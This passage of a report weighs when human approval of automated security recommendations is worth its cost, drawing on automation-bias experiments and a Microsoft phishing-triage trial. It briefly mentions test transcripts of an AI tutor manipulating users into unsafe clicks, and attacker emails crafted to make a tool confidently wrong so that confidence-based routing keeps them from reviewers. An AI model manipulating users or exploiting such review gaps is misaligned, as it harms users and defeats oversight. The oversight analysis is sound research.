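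A 2% error rate across 1,000 buckets could mean 20 unrelated mistakes spread over a year. It could also mean no mistakes for months, then 20 in one morning because the traffic logs failed and made the buckets look unused. The second case is worse because 20 outages at once could overwhelm the staff who have to reverse them.

C is also easy to miscount when one error is repeated across many machines. If a bad library update costs $50 per machine and one recommendation updates 4,000 machines, the mistake costs $200,000. A $4 review of that recommendation is well worth it, even though a $50 loss alone would seem far too small to justify one. Asking someone to approve each machine's update separately would cost $16,000, and the reviewer would probably give the same answer every time.

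One mistake can also cause others. For example, a tool that wrongly closes a bucket might treat the resulting silence as evidence that related buckets are unused. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm from each unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that nobody reviews. In its example, the basic harm per action is a third of the cost of review, so reviewing everything is wasteful, but the rising harm still makes it best to review about a fifth of the actions. The paper describes the model as conceptual and does not estimate it from data, so the fifth isn't a target.

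Averages are also unreliable when a few mistakes cause most of the harm. C would still average $5,000 if 99 of every 100 wrong closures cost $100 and the other cost about $490,000. A company that had seen 50 wrong closures would have a 60% chance of having seen none of the expensive ones. In that case, it would estimate C at $100 and drop a review that was well worth keeping. At a 2% error rate, it would have processed about 2,500 recommendations, which might seem like plenty of experience.

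Even the correct average may be a poor guide for a small company that could not survive a $490,000 loss. Such a company might reasonably pay more for review than the formula supports, just as people buy insurance.

### When the reviewer misses what the tool missed

Multiplying p by d is safe only if d describes the mistakes this tool makes. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) gives the chance that a mistake gets past both a system and its checker as the product of their error rates plus a covariance, which is positive when both tend to fail on the same cases.

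Suppose 900 of the 1,000 buckets are ordinary, and outside partners collect files from the other 100 once a quarter. The tool uses a month of traffic and is wrong about 9 ordinary buckets and 11 partner buckets. The reviewer catches 6 of the ordinary mistakes but none of the partner mistakes, because they look at the same month of traffic.

If the company had tested this reviewer by planting mistakes evenly across all 1,000 buckets, it would have measured d at 60%. But the reviewer catches 6 of the tool's own 20 mistakes, or 30%. Ghanem proposes measuring this gap by dividing the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by its miss rate on planted ones. Here that is 70% divided by 40%, or 1.75. A ratio of 1 would mean that the tool and the reviewer fail independently.

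Ghanem expects a person to share fewer blind spots with a language model than a second model would, because people learn from different experience. This seems likely, but it doesn't make people's errors independent. Ghanem cites an older experiment in which programmers who worked separately from the same specification wrote programs that failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ghanem also hypothesizes, with only indirect evidence so far, that reviewers will share more of the model's errors if they see its verdict before forming their own.

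In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) makes a similar argument about engineers who look for hazards in machines such as robots. An engineer who starts from an AI's list tends to check the items on it instead of looking for what is missing, and may doubt any concern the AI didn't raise. In Siddique's worked example, an engineer alone finds 85% of the hazards, but one who starts with the AI's analysis and has less time finds only 68%. The size of this drop depends on assumed values that, as Siddique acknowledges, nobody has measured in safety engineering. Finding every hazard is also a broader task than approving one fix, although an analyst who asks what else might use a bucket is doing something similar.

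A reviewer can miss a bad recommendation because the summary leaves out information they need. If the screen shows a storage bucket's name, permissions and severity score but not what reads from it, even a careful analyst can't tell from it that a website needs the bucket. Extra time helps only if the analyst uses it to look elsewhere. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and confidently missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks that could not reveal them.

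### Sending some cases to people

A company can review some buckets and not others. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) tested a way to divide cases between people and a machine, using photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors and an algorithm judged whether each patient needed to see a specialist for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by high blood sugar. The researchers took the correct answer to be a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion.

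Dividing the images between doctors and the algorithm reduced the error rate to roughly 3.5%. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%, so the averages alone would have favored giving every image to the algorithm.

The researchers trained two more networks to divide the images, one to predict the algorithm's errors and the other to predict the doctors'. They gave the algorithm the images on which it had the greatest expected advantage, which left time for several doctors to judge each remaining image. The gain came partly from those extra opinions and partly from the roughly 5% of images on which doctors did better than the algorithm.

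The algorithm made no errors on the 44% of images that ranked highest for automation. With a simpler ranking, based only on the algorithm's own uncertainty, it made no errors on the top 35%. Raghu and colleagues point out that automating such cases makes sense even to someone who considers a machine's error much worse than a doctor's.

Security teams should expect weaker results than those in the imaging study. A group of cases with no errors in one test can contain errors later, especially when an attacker can write an email designed to raise the tool's confidence. In the study's main results, the doctors also judged the images without seeing the algorithm's answer, whereas an approver usually sees the tool's recommendation before deciding.

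The difficult part is predicting which cases will go wrong. Raghu and colleagues got much better results when they ranked images by true error rates, which nobody would know in practice, than when they used their predictions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. A buyer who compared only their accuracy could have to review about a third more cases.

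For buckets, a simple script that searched a full year of traffic might be enough, since it would find the 100 buckets that partners use once a quarter. The company could spend its $4,000 of reviewer time on those alone, at $40 each, which should cover a phone call to the owner. If the calls caught 9 of the 11 mistakes among these buckets, the same budget would stop nine wrong closures instead of six. The nine mistakes among ordinary buckets would go through, so the company should first check that those are easy to reverse.

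### When nobody knows the costs

Few security teams know the numbers this arithmetic requires. Most of the practitioners in Bromiley's survey don't track precision, which they would need to estimate p. The cost of closing a bucket also depends on what uses it, which a company may discover only by closing it. Someone who wants to drop or keep review can easily choose inputs that give the desired answer.

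This is a good reason to distrust a precise result, but a team can decide without one. Lijo recommends reporting the price at which a decision changes, so that readers can compare it with their own stakes. A team may not know whether a wrong closure costs $3,000 or $8,000, but both are far above the $538 threshold.

The threshold can also be a range. Suppose the team thinks the tool is wrong between 1% and 4% of the time, and the reviewer catches between 30% and 80% of the mistakes. If the other costs stay the same, the break-even C is between $200 and about $2,160. The $5,000 website bucket needs a reviewer because it is above this range, and the $100 test bucket can go without one because it is below. Better measurements are worth paying for only for buckets within the range.

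Review can't be worth its cost if p·C is less than r, where p is the chance that a recommendation is wrong, C is the cost of the mistake, and r is the cost of a review. This is true however good the reviewers are, because even a perfect reviewer who never delays or blocks a correct fix saves at most p·C per review on average. At a 2% error rate and $4 per review, checking isn't worth its cost when a mistake would cost less than $200.

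Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) provide some evidence in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* that rough cost estimates can be enough to decide which alerts to escalate. They simulated analysts who escalated or closed security alerts, and assumed that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Analysts should then escalate any alert with at least a 9% chance of being an attack. Combining this rule with better-calibrated probabilities and extra caution about uncertain alerts reduced the total cost by 83% compared with a 50% threshold for one of their two detection models.

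The new rule also did better at cost ratios from 5:1 to 20:1, so a team that knew only that its ratio fell in this range would still have chosen correctly. However, a 50% threshold is easy to beat when missed attacks cost so much more than false alarms, and no real analysts took part.

Bounds don't work when nobody can set an upper limit on C. A team that doesn't know what reads from a bucket can't rule out the $490,000 mistake, and a more precise estimate of the reviewer's time won't help. The team can keep the review for that bucket until it finds out, or cap the loss by limiting how much any single action can affect. An upper limit on p is easier to get because the team can check past recommendations, although establishing a very low limit takes many trial cases.

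## Experiments on people who check automated advice

A log of past recommendations can show how often a tool is wrong. To learn how many of its mistakes a reviewer would catch, researchers have to give people bad advice and count how often they follow it. Psychologists have done this since the 1990s, first with students and pilots in flight simulators, then with doctors, and recently with people who check the output of language models. People caught from about a fifth to about three-quarters of the wrong advice, depending on the study.

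### A hundred events in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives more detail on what is very likely the same experiment.

Eighty students each flew eight trials of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required them to press a button, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Its users knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

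Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed (41%), while students without it overlooked 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%). Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six.

The second result matters more for human review, because an approval step can only stop commission errors. These students caught about a third of the wrong instructions, although checking one took only a glance at a gauge they knew to be accurate. They also underestimated the aid, guessing on average that 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. In Lijo's model, a worker who underestimates a tool checks it more than necessary, but these students didn't check enough.

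Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the results as a warning about modern cockpits, but the aid helped overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, because they did much better when the aid was right. According to the published abstract, students without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events where the aid failed but not of all 100 events together. The overall score is the right figure for deciding whether to buy such an aid, while the 65% is more useful for judging how much protection a person checking the aid provides.

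### Attention, crews and instructions

The joystick task probably explains part of the 65%. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the existing experiments and found that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention. A SOC analyst who approves deletions between phone calls faces similar competition for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

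The evidence on instructions is mixed, perhaps because they can reduce errors without preventing them. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, describes a flight simulation in which participants who had been told about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than the others. Crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone, so requiring two security analysts to approve each deletion might catch few extra mistakes while doubling the analyst time.

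### What the 7% counts

In medicine, the standard review is *Automation Bias: A Systematic Review of Frequency, Effect Mediators, and Mitigators* (2012) by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. They proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report in *Stuck on Suggestions* that Goddard and colleagues found rates of 6% to 11%.

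Rosbach and colleagues then applied the same measure to 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, and repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it was on the same side as the true percentage of a 25% threshold, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to a wrong answer.

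The 7% figure is low, but the 560 estimates include those for which the AI was right. Reviewers' catch rates depend on the share of wrong advice they accept. If the AI had been wrong in about a fifth of the 560 estimates, for example, the 38 cases of automation bias would be about a third of its mistakes. An organisation that read "7% automation bias" as "reviewers catch 93% of mistakes" would therefore badly overestimate its reviewers.

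The AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. Around the 25% threshold, however, 38 estimates changed from right to wrong after its advice, and 29 changed from wrong to right. Some changes in both directions were probably ordinary inconsistency, but the study couldn't measure how many because no group repeated the task without the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues also put a ten-second countdown on half the images. The experts made 19 of these harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 points without it.

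*Black Box Warning* reports a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that comes closer to measuring a catch rate. Clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. The clinicians caught about three-quarters of the mistakes, perhaps partly because a trained reader can check the diagnosis against the recording. An analyst approving the closure of a storage bucket rarely has such direct evidence.

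### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

In the flight simulator, six of every 94 instructions were wrong. A good security tool might be wrong far less often, but that makes each remaining mistake harder to spot. People miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

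The table applies these miss rates to 1,000 security recommendations. It is only an illustration, since reading a recommendation differs from searching a picture.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Mistakes in 1,000 | Share missed | Mistakes missed | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 | 465 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 | 84 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |

A more accurate AI is still safer because fewer mistakes get through in total, but the reviewer contributes much less. When the error rate drops from 10% to 1%, the reviewer still reads 1,000 recommendations but catches 7 mistakes instead of 84. Even 7 is probably optimistic, because the tools in Wolfe's images were no better hidden when they were rare, whereas the mistakes an improved AI still makes are likely to be less obvious.

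In a later series of experiments, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people could still tell targets from clutter when targets were rare. What changed was how much evidence they needed before they reported one. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty, explains why. Suppose a reviewer notices something odd about a recommendation. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common that oddity is among wrong recommendations than among right ones. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should reject the recommendation only if

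**likelihood ratio > (1 − p) / p**

where p is the share of recommendations that are wrong. If 2% are wrong, the ratio has to exceed 49. If 0.2% are wrong, it has to exceed 499, so an oddity that justified rejection last year might no longer do so.

It is therefore partly reasonable to miss more of the rare mistakes. But this formula treats all errors as equally bad. If applying a wrong fix is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, both thresholds should be a tenth as high, at about 5 and 50. A reviewer who has approved 400 correct fixes in a row may well forget this, especially if colleagues complain about every unnecessary rejection and nobody notices a bad approval for weeks.

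Some of the effect may come from people pressing the button carelessly. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. However, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in harder searches people still often missed rare targets, even when they could correct themselves. An undo button next to "Approve" would be easy to add and might help, but it wouldn't solve the problem.

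In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock tested whether people miss more email attacks when attacks are rare. Each participant handled 300 messages in simulated office work, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock described a prevalence paradox in which people become worse at catching the remaining attacks as filters remove more of them. Each participant at the 1% rate faced only three attacks, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

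Participants in the experiment looked for rare attacks among ordinary messages, whereas an analyst approving quarantines looks for the rare ordinary message among apparent attacks. The same mechanism should apply, but the experiment does not show that it is equally strong.

The remedy that worked in the later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues was to give people short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback, which helped them keep a better threshold when targets became rare again. A SOC could similarly give analysts a batch of recommendations with known mistakes and tell them immediately which ones they missed.

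### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

Someone who misses many of a tool's mistakes could still improve the final decisions if they don't overrule too many of its correct answers. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The second gap was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and the results varied a lot.

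Whether combining people with AI helped depended on which was better alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%, so adding people lowered the AI's accuracy. In another, on bird images, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task are presumably also better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

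This weakens the case for having people approve routine fixes, since organisations tend to buy tools for tasks that the tools do well. But Vaccaro and colleagues mostly compared overall performance, which doesn't show whether the mistakes were minor or serious. A reviewer who wrongly rejects ten harmless quarantines but stops one disastrous bucket closure lowers the combined accuracy, yet may save the company a lot of money.

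In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied why combining human and AI judgment gives disappointing results. Professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's predictions helped only when the AI was confident and made the assessments worse when it was uncertain.

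The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also wrongly treated its prediction as independent of theirs, though both came from the same image. Suppose a disease is 50% likely before anyone sees the X-ray, and a radiologist and an AI each raise that to 90% because of the same shadow. If their evidence were independent, the combined probability would be almost 99%, but because both relied on the same shadow, it should stay close to 90%.

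Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless someone can correct these errors, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. An approval step gives every case to a person who sees the AI's recommendation. But the finding about clinical history supports keeping a reviewer who has information the tool lacks.

### Choosing the cases people should see

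Dividing the cases works only if the organisation can tell which ones the AI will get wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used the AI's confidence to do this in fact-checking. The AI judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate and was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. The researchers kept the AI's answer when it was confident and used people's majority answer for the other 280 sentences (about 15%). On those, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The combined accuracy was 89.3%.

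Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on a wider range of problems, including science questions, long documents and the detection of deceptive AI behavior. The best combination of people and AI was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, and the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing couldn't have gained much more than that. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably leave people even fewer errors to correct.

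In the tests of deception, the AI's confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If an attacker's message makes a security tool confidently wrong, analysts will never see the message under a rule that sends them only uncertain cases.

But people also got their best results in the deception tests. In one test, some transcripts showed an AI tutor trying to get a user to do something unsafe, such as click a suspicious link. People judged the transcripts correctly slightly more often than the AI did (83.3% compared with 81.7%). They tended to notice manipulation, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. The participants were members of the public, so trained analysts might add more. A phishing team could send people the messages that depend on a persuasive story and let software handle those with a known malicious link.

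### Do experts do better?

Most of the people in the two complementarity studies were paid online workers, who had no reason to care whether a sentence was accurate once they had been paid. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that such participants may account for much of the automation bias in the literature. Of the studies they reviewed that found the bias, five used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. These workers often made judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Another three studies found much weaker bias among experts doing realistic work. The four studies that found little or no bias all used experts on tasks from their own field.

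Their count is slightly off, because they report nine studies with automation bias but divide them into groups of five, two and three, which add up to ten. The set is also small, and the expert studies differed from the others in more than expertise. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it is consistent with Rosbach and colleagues' finding that the more experienced pathologists in their study relied less on the AI.

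However, a mammography experiment shows that experts can do badly even on a familiar task. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when it was wrong |
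|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still got over half wrong. Some of those errors would have happened without any advice, so the drop in accuracy overstates the harm from the suggestions. But 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, so the problem should have been easier to notice than with a tool that is wrong 2% of the time.

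SOC analysts are experts too, and they have a stake in their employer's security. But an analyst who has to review hundreds of near-identical proposed deletions before the end of a shift also has a reason to rush, like the Mechanical Turk workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Expertise probably helps most when analysts have time to use it and see a reason to.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

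Making people decide before they see advice could keep it from distorting their judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Participants using these methods relied less on wrong advice than those who only saw a recommendation with an explanation. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others.

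In a SOC, the method would require the analyst to read each reported email and judge it before seeing the AI's verdict. This would likely catch more mistakes, but the analyst would do all the work the tool was supposed to save. It makes sense for a few high-stakes decisions, such as isolating a critical server. For routine quarantines, the firm might as well have the analyst triage the messages without the tool.

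### Evidence without a verdict

An option that takes fewer resources is to show people what the AI found and let them draw their own conclusions. Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of their fact-checking assistant with no assistance. The only version that clearly improved accuracy on the difficult sentences showed web searches and quotations from the sources, without the AI's reasoning or its answer. People with this version were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people working alone.

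The improvement came from sentences the AI had judged correctly, where the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences the AI had judged wrongly, accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, which is no real difference. So the evidence helped people reach the right answer without leading them into the AI's mistakes, but it didn't noticeably help them catch those mistakes.

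The benefit also disappeared with practice. By a later round, people working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and the evidence no longer helped participants on the difficult ones. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. A security team that tested its approval screen on new employees might therefore choose a design that hinders those employees a year later.

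The tool's verdict is hard to hide in an approval step, because a request to approve closing a bucket shows that the tool recommends closing it. The screen could instead list who has read files from the bucket in the past year and let the analyst decide what to do. That would move the decision from level 5 on the ten-level scale to level 2 or 3, where the tool offers options and a person chooses, but it would take more time than clicking "Approve".

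### Explanations and accountability

Many of the practitioners covered earlier in this report want better explanations before they give AI more freedom. Explanations help when the AI is right. Jain and colleagues found that people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict got 84% to 86% of sentences right when the AI was right, but did worse than people with no help when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy didn't improve. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant benefit from explanations across the experiments they reviewed.

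Showing the opposing case doesn't fix this either. Jain and colleagues gave some people two AI arguments, one for each answer. These people weren't misled when the AI was wrong, but they didn't benefit when it was right, so they may have ignored both arguments.

Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's main answer was right and by 5.3 when it was wrong, but only the first increase was statistically significant. They describe this as over-reliance, which may be a bit strong, since people did no worse on the AI's mistakes than they would have alone. But people often settled on the first suggestion even when the second was correct, and on tedious tasks they used the suggestions as a shortcut instead of checking them.

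Holding reviewers accountable has had mixed results in experiments. *Check the box!* cites a flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't prove that the feeling caused the checking.

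Putting an analyst's name beside each approval may not make the analyst more careful, and asking for a written reason afterwards might not reveal much. Some pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study remembered seeing cues that had not been there, because they would have expected to see them. An analyst who approved a bad deletion could similarly have an honest but false memory of checking the sender's domain.

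### Rules that assume a good reviewer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green uses this kind of evidence to assess 41 policies on algorithms used by public bodies, for example to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The policies ban decisions made solely by machine, require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, or require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm, because promising a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and blame the official in charge when something goes wrong.

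Green's first point applies fairly directly to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid was unreliable and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both to public review. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms run unsupervised.

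The best reply is that a check can be worth having even if it often fails. The clinicians reading electrocardiograms missed a quarter of the computer's wrong diagnoses, but without them patients would have been exposed to them all. Under the cost rule in the previous section, even a reviewer who catches only a third of the mistakes is worth the expense if each mistake is costly enough. Green's evidence also comes partly from badly designed oversight, and some designs do better.

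This reply is convincing for decisions about someone's liberty or medical treatment, where preventing one error can justify many hours of checking. Green's demand for evidence still stands, because nobody can tell whether a check is worth the effort without measuring what it catches. The reply is a much weaker defense of human approval for low-risk security fixes. If an analyst catches a third of the newsletters that a filter wrongly quarantines, the benefit is that a few people don't have to retrieve them from a folder.

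## Experiments with security analysts

Few of those experiments involved people who check security alerts for a living. Malamas and Koutras note in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* that studies of trust in automation grounded in security operations remain limited. The most useful experiment is a randomised trial of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which sorts emails reported by employees. Bono (2025) reports the results in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

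### Twenty-five reported emails

The trial used 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each judged whether 25 emails were malicious, working from screenshots, the message text and attachments that Microsoft had made safe to open. Most earned between $35 and $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. A correct answer scored four points on a malicious email and one point on a harmless one, because a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm.

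Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The aware group (56 people) saw the emails that the agent had judged malicious first, with its verdict and a short explanation. They also learned that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
- The blind group (59 people) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but didn't know that an AI had chosen it.

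The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so the trial included invented mistakes for the analysts to catch. For example, a phishing email that impersonated Microsoft 365 came with a "not malicious" verdict and the explanation the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

Each queue contained five malicious emails and 20 harmless ones. One malicious email had a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email had a false "malicious" verdict, so the agent appeared to have 80% precision and 80% recall. Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples are close to these figures.

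### Where the 6.5 comes from

Analysts using the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This figure assumes the agent closes every email it judges harmless and analysts read only the rest, which is how the product works. In the experiment, the aware group read all 25 emails, so Bono calculated the result by combining the group's answers on the emails the agent judged malicious with the agent's verdicts on the others.

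Most of the gain comes from reducing the number of emails analysts read. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious, and the agent makes no mistakes. Analysts without the agent would read all 1,000 and catch 79% of the attacks, or 93. Analysts with it would read only the 118 malicious emails and confirm 88% of them, or 104, which is about nine times as many attacks per email read. The gain per minute is smaller, largely because the aware group spent 53% longer on each malicious email than the control group did. By the trial's estimate, which uses the blind group for comparison, 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue and 17% from the verdicts and explanations.

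Pinkston's *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (2025), Microsoft's announcement of the finished product, reports this result as "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts". But analysts in the example find only about 11% more attacks, though they find them much faster.

The trial also gives accuracy figures for a perfect agent and for one with 80% precision and recall. The F1 score combines precision and recall.

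| | Control group | With a perfect agent | With an 80% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The 100% precision is automatic, since analysts who see only malicious emails can't raise a false alarm. The recall figures are more important. Bono's conclusion that the productivity gains imply no loss of protection seems too generous, even though the study found no statistically significant fall in recall with the 80% agent. If that agent closes a fifth of the attacks before analysts see them, recall can't exceed 80% however good the analysts are. The control group reached 79%, so analysts using the agent would need to confirm almost every attack they see to match it.

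### When the agent was wrong

The next table shows how often aware analysts agreed with each kind of verdict and how often the control group reached the same answer without seeing the verdict.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, but wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, and correct | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, but wrong | 46% | 17% |

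The last row shows automation bias, which also occurs in aviation and medicine. A false "not malicious" verdict raised the share of attacks that analysts missed from 17% to 46%, even though they knew such verdicts were sometimes wrong. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried about this, and described a shift in concern from false alarms to attacks missed through over-reliance. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes another study in which people using a language model sometimes followed its wrong suggestions on harder security tasks.

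False "malicious" verdicts had no statistically significant effect, and Bono concludes that analysts weren't rubber-stamping them. The extra time analysts spent on malicious emails supports this. But each analyst saw only one false "malicious" verdict, so the comparison uses about 108 answers, too few to rule out a 20-point increase in the share of false alarms that analysts accept.

The analysts also weren't very good at spotting false alarms, with or without the agent's verdict. Those who saw the wrong verdict accepted it 54% of the time, and those who didn't see it made the same mistake 48% of the time.

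### Approving a quarantine

According to *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, the agent's malicious verdicts feed into AIR, which proposes deletions that an analyst must still approve.

The trial's figures give a rough idea of what that approval achieves, although the trial didn't test it. Suppose an agent recommends 100 deletions, of which 80 are right. Analysts who catch 46% of the wrong ones save about nine harmless emails, but they also reject 12% of the right ones, which leaves about ten phishing emails in inboxes. Even ignoring the analysts' time, approval would help only if deleting a harmless email did slightly more harm than leaving a phishing email in place. For most emails it surely doesn't, particularly since staff can restore a soft-deleted message.

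If the agent were always right, as it was on the 93 emails, human approval would prevent no errors and would leave 12 of every 100 phishing emails in place. The earlier storage bucket example assumed that reviewers reject only 3% of correct fixes, a quarter of the rate in this trial.

Analysts at a real company know more about its email, so they would probably do better. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports that analysts in a live SOC overruled an AI companion on seven tickets, closing them as benign after it had classified them as malicious. Only one of the seven was a clear AI error.

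### Closing reports that nobody has read

According to Microsoft's documentation, when the agent classifies a reported email as harmless, it marks the report as a false positive and closes it. It leaves malicious cases open for an analyst. *Announcing Public Preview* puts false positives at over 90% of reported emails in most organisations, so most verdicts take effect without anyone checking them.

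The number of attacks that get through depends on the agent's recall and on how common attacks are. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 reported emails if the agent had 80% precision and recall and analysts performed as they did in the trial.

| Share malicious | Attacks | Closed unread by the agent | Rejected by analysts | Total missed | Missed if analysts read everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
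| 5% | 50 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 9 |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 19 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 19 | 59 | 38 |
| 30% | 300 | 60 | 29 | 89 | 56 |

Aware analysts caught 54% of the attacks the agent had called harmless, so reading the closed emails has more benefit than Bono suggests in arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway. Cost is a better argument against reading them. When 20% of reports are malicious, analysts would read 800 closed emails to find 22 attacks, or about 37 emails per attack. At $4 per review, that is $148 for each attack found. When only 5% are malicious, the cost rises to about $700. In either case, analysts would also raise over 100 false alarms, because they called 14% of harmless emails malicious even when the agent had cleared them.

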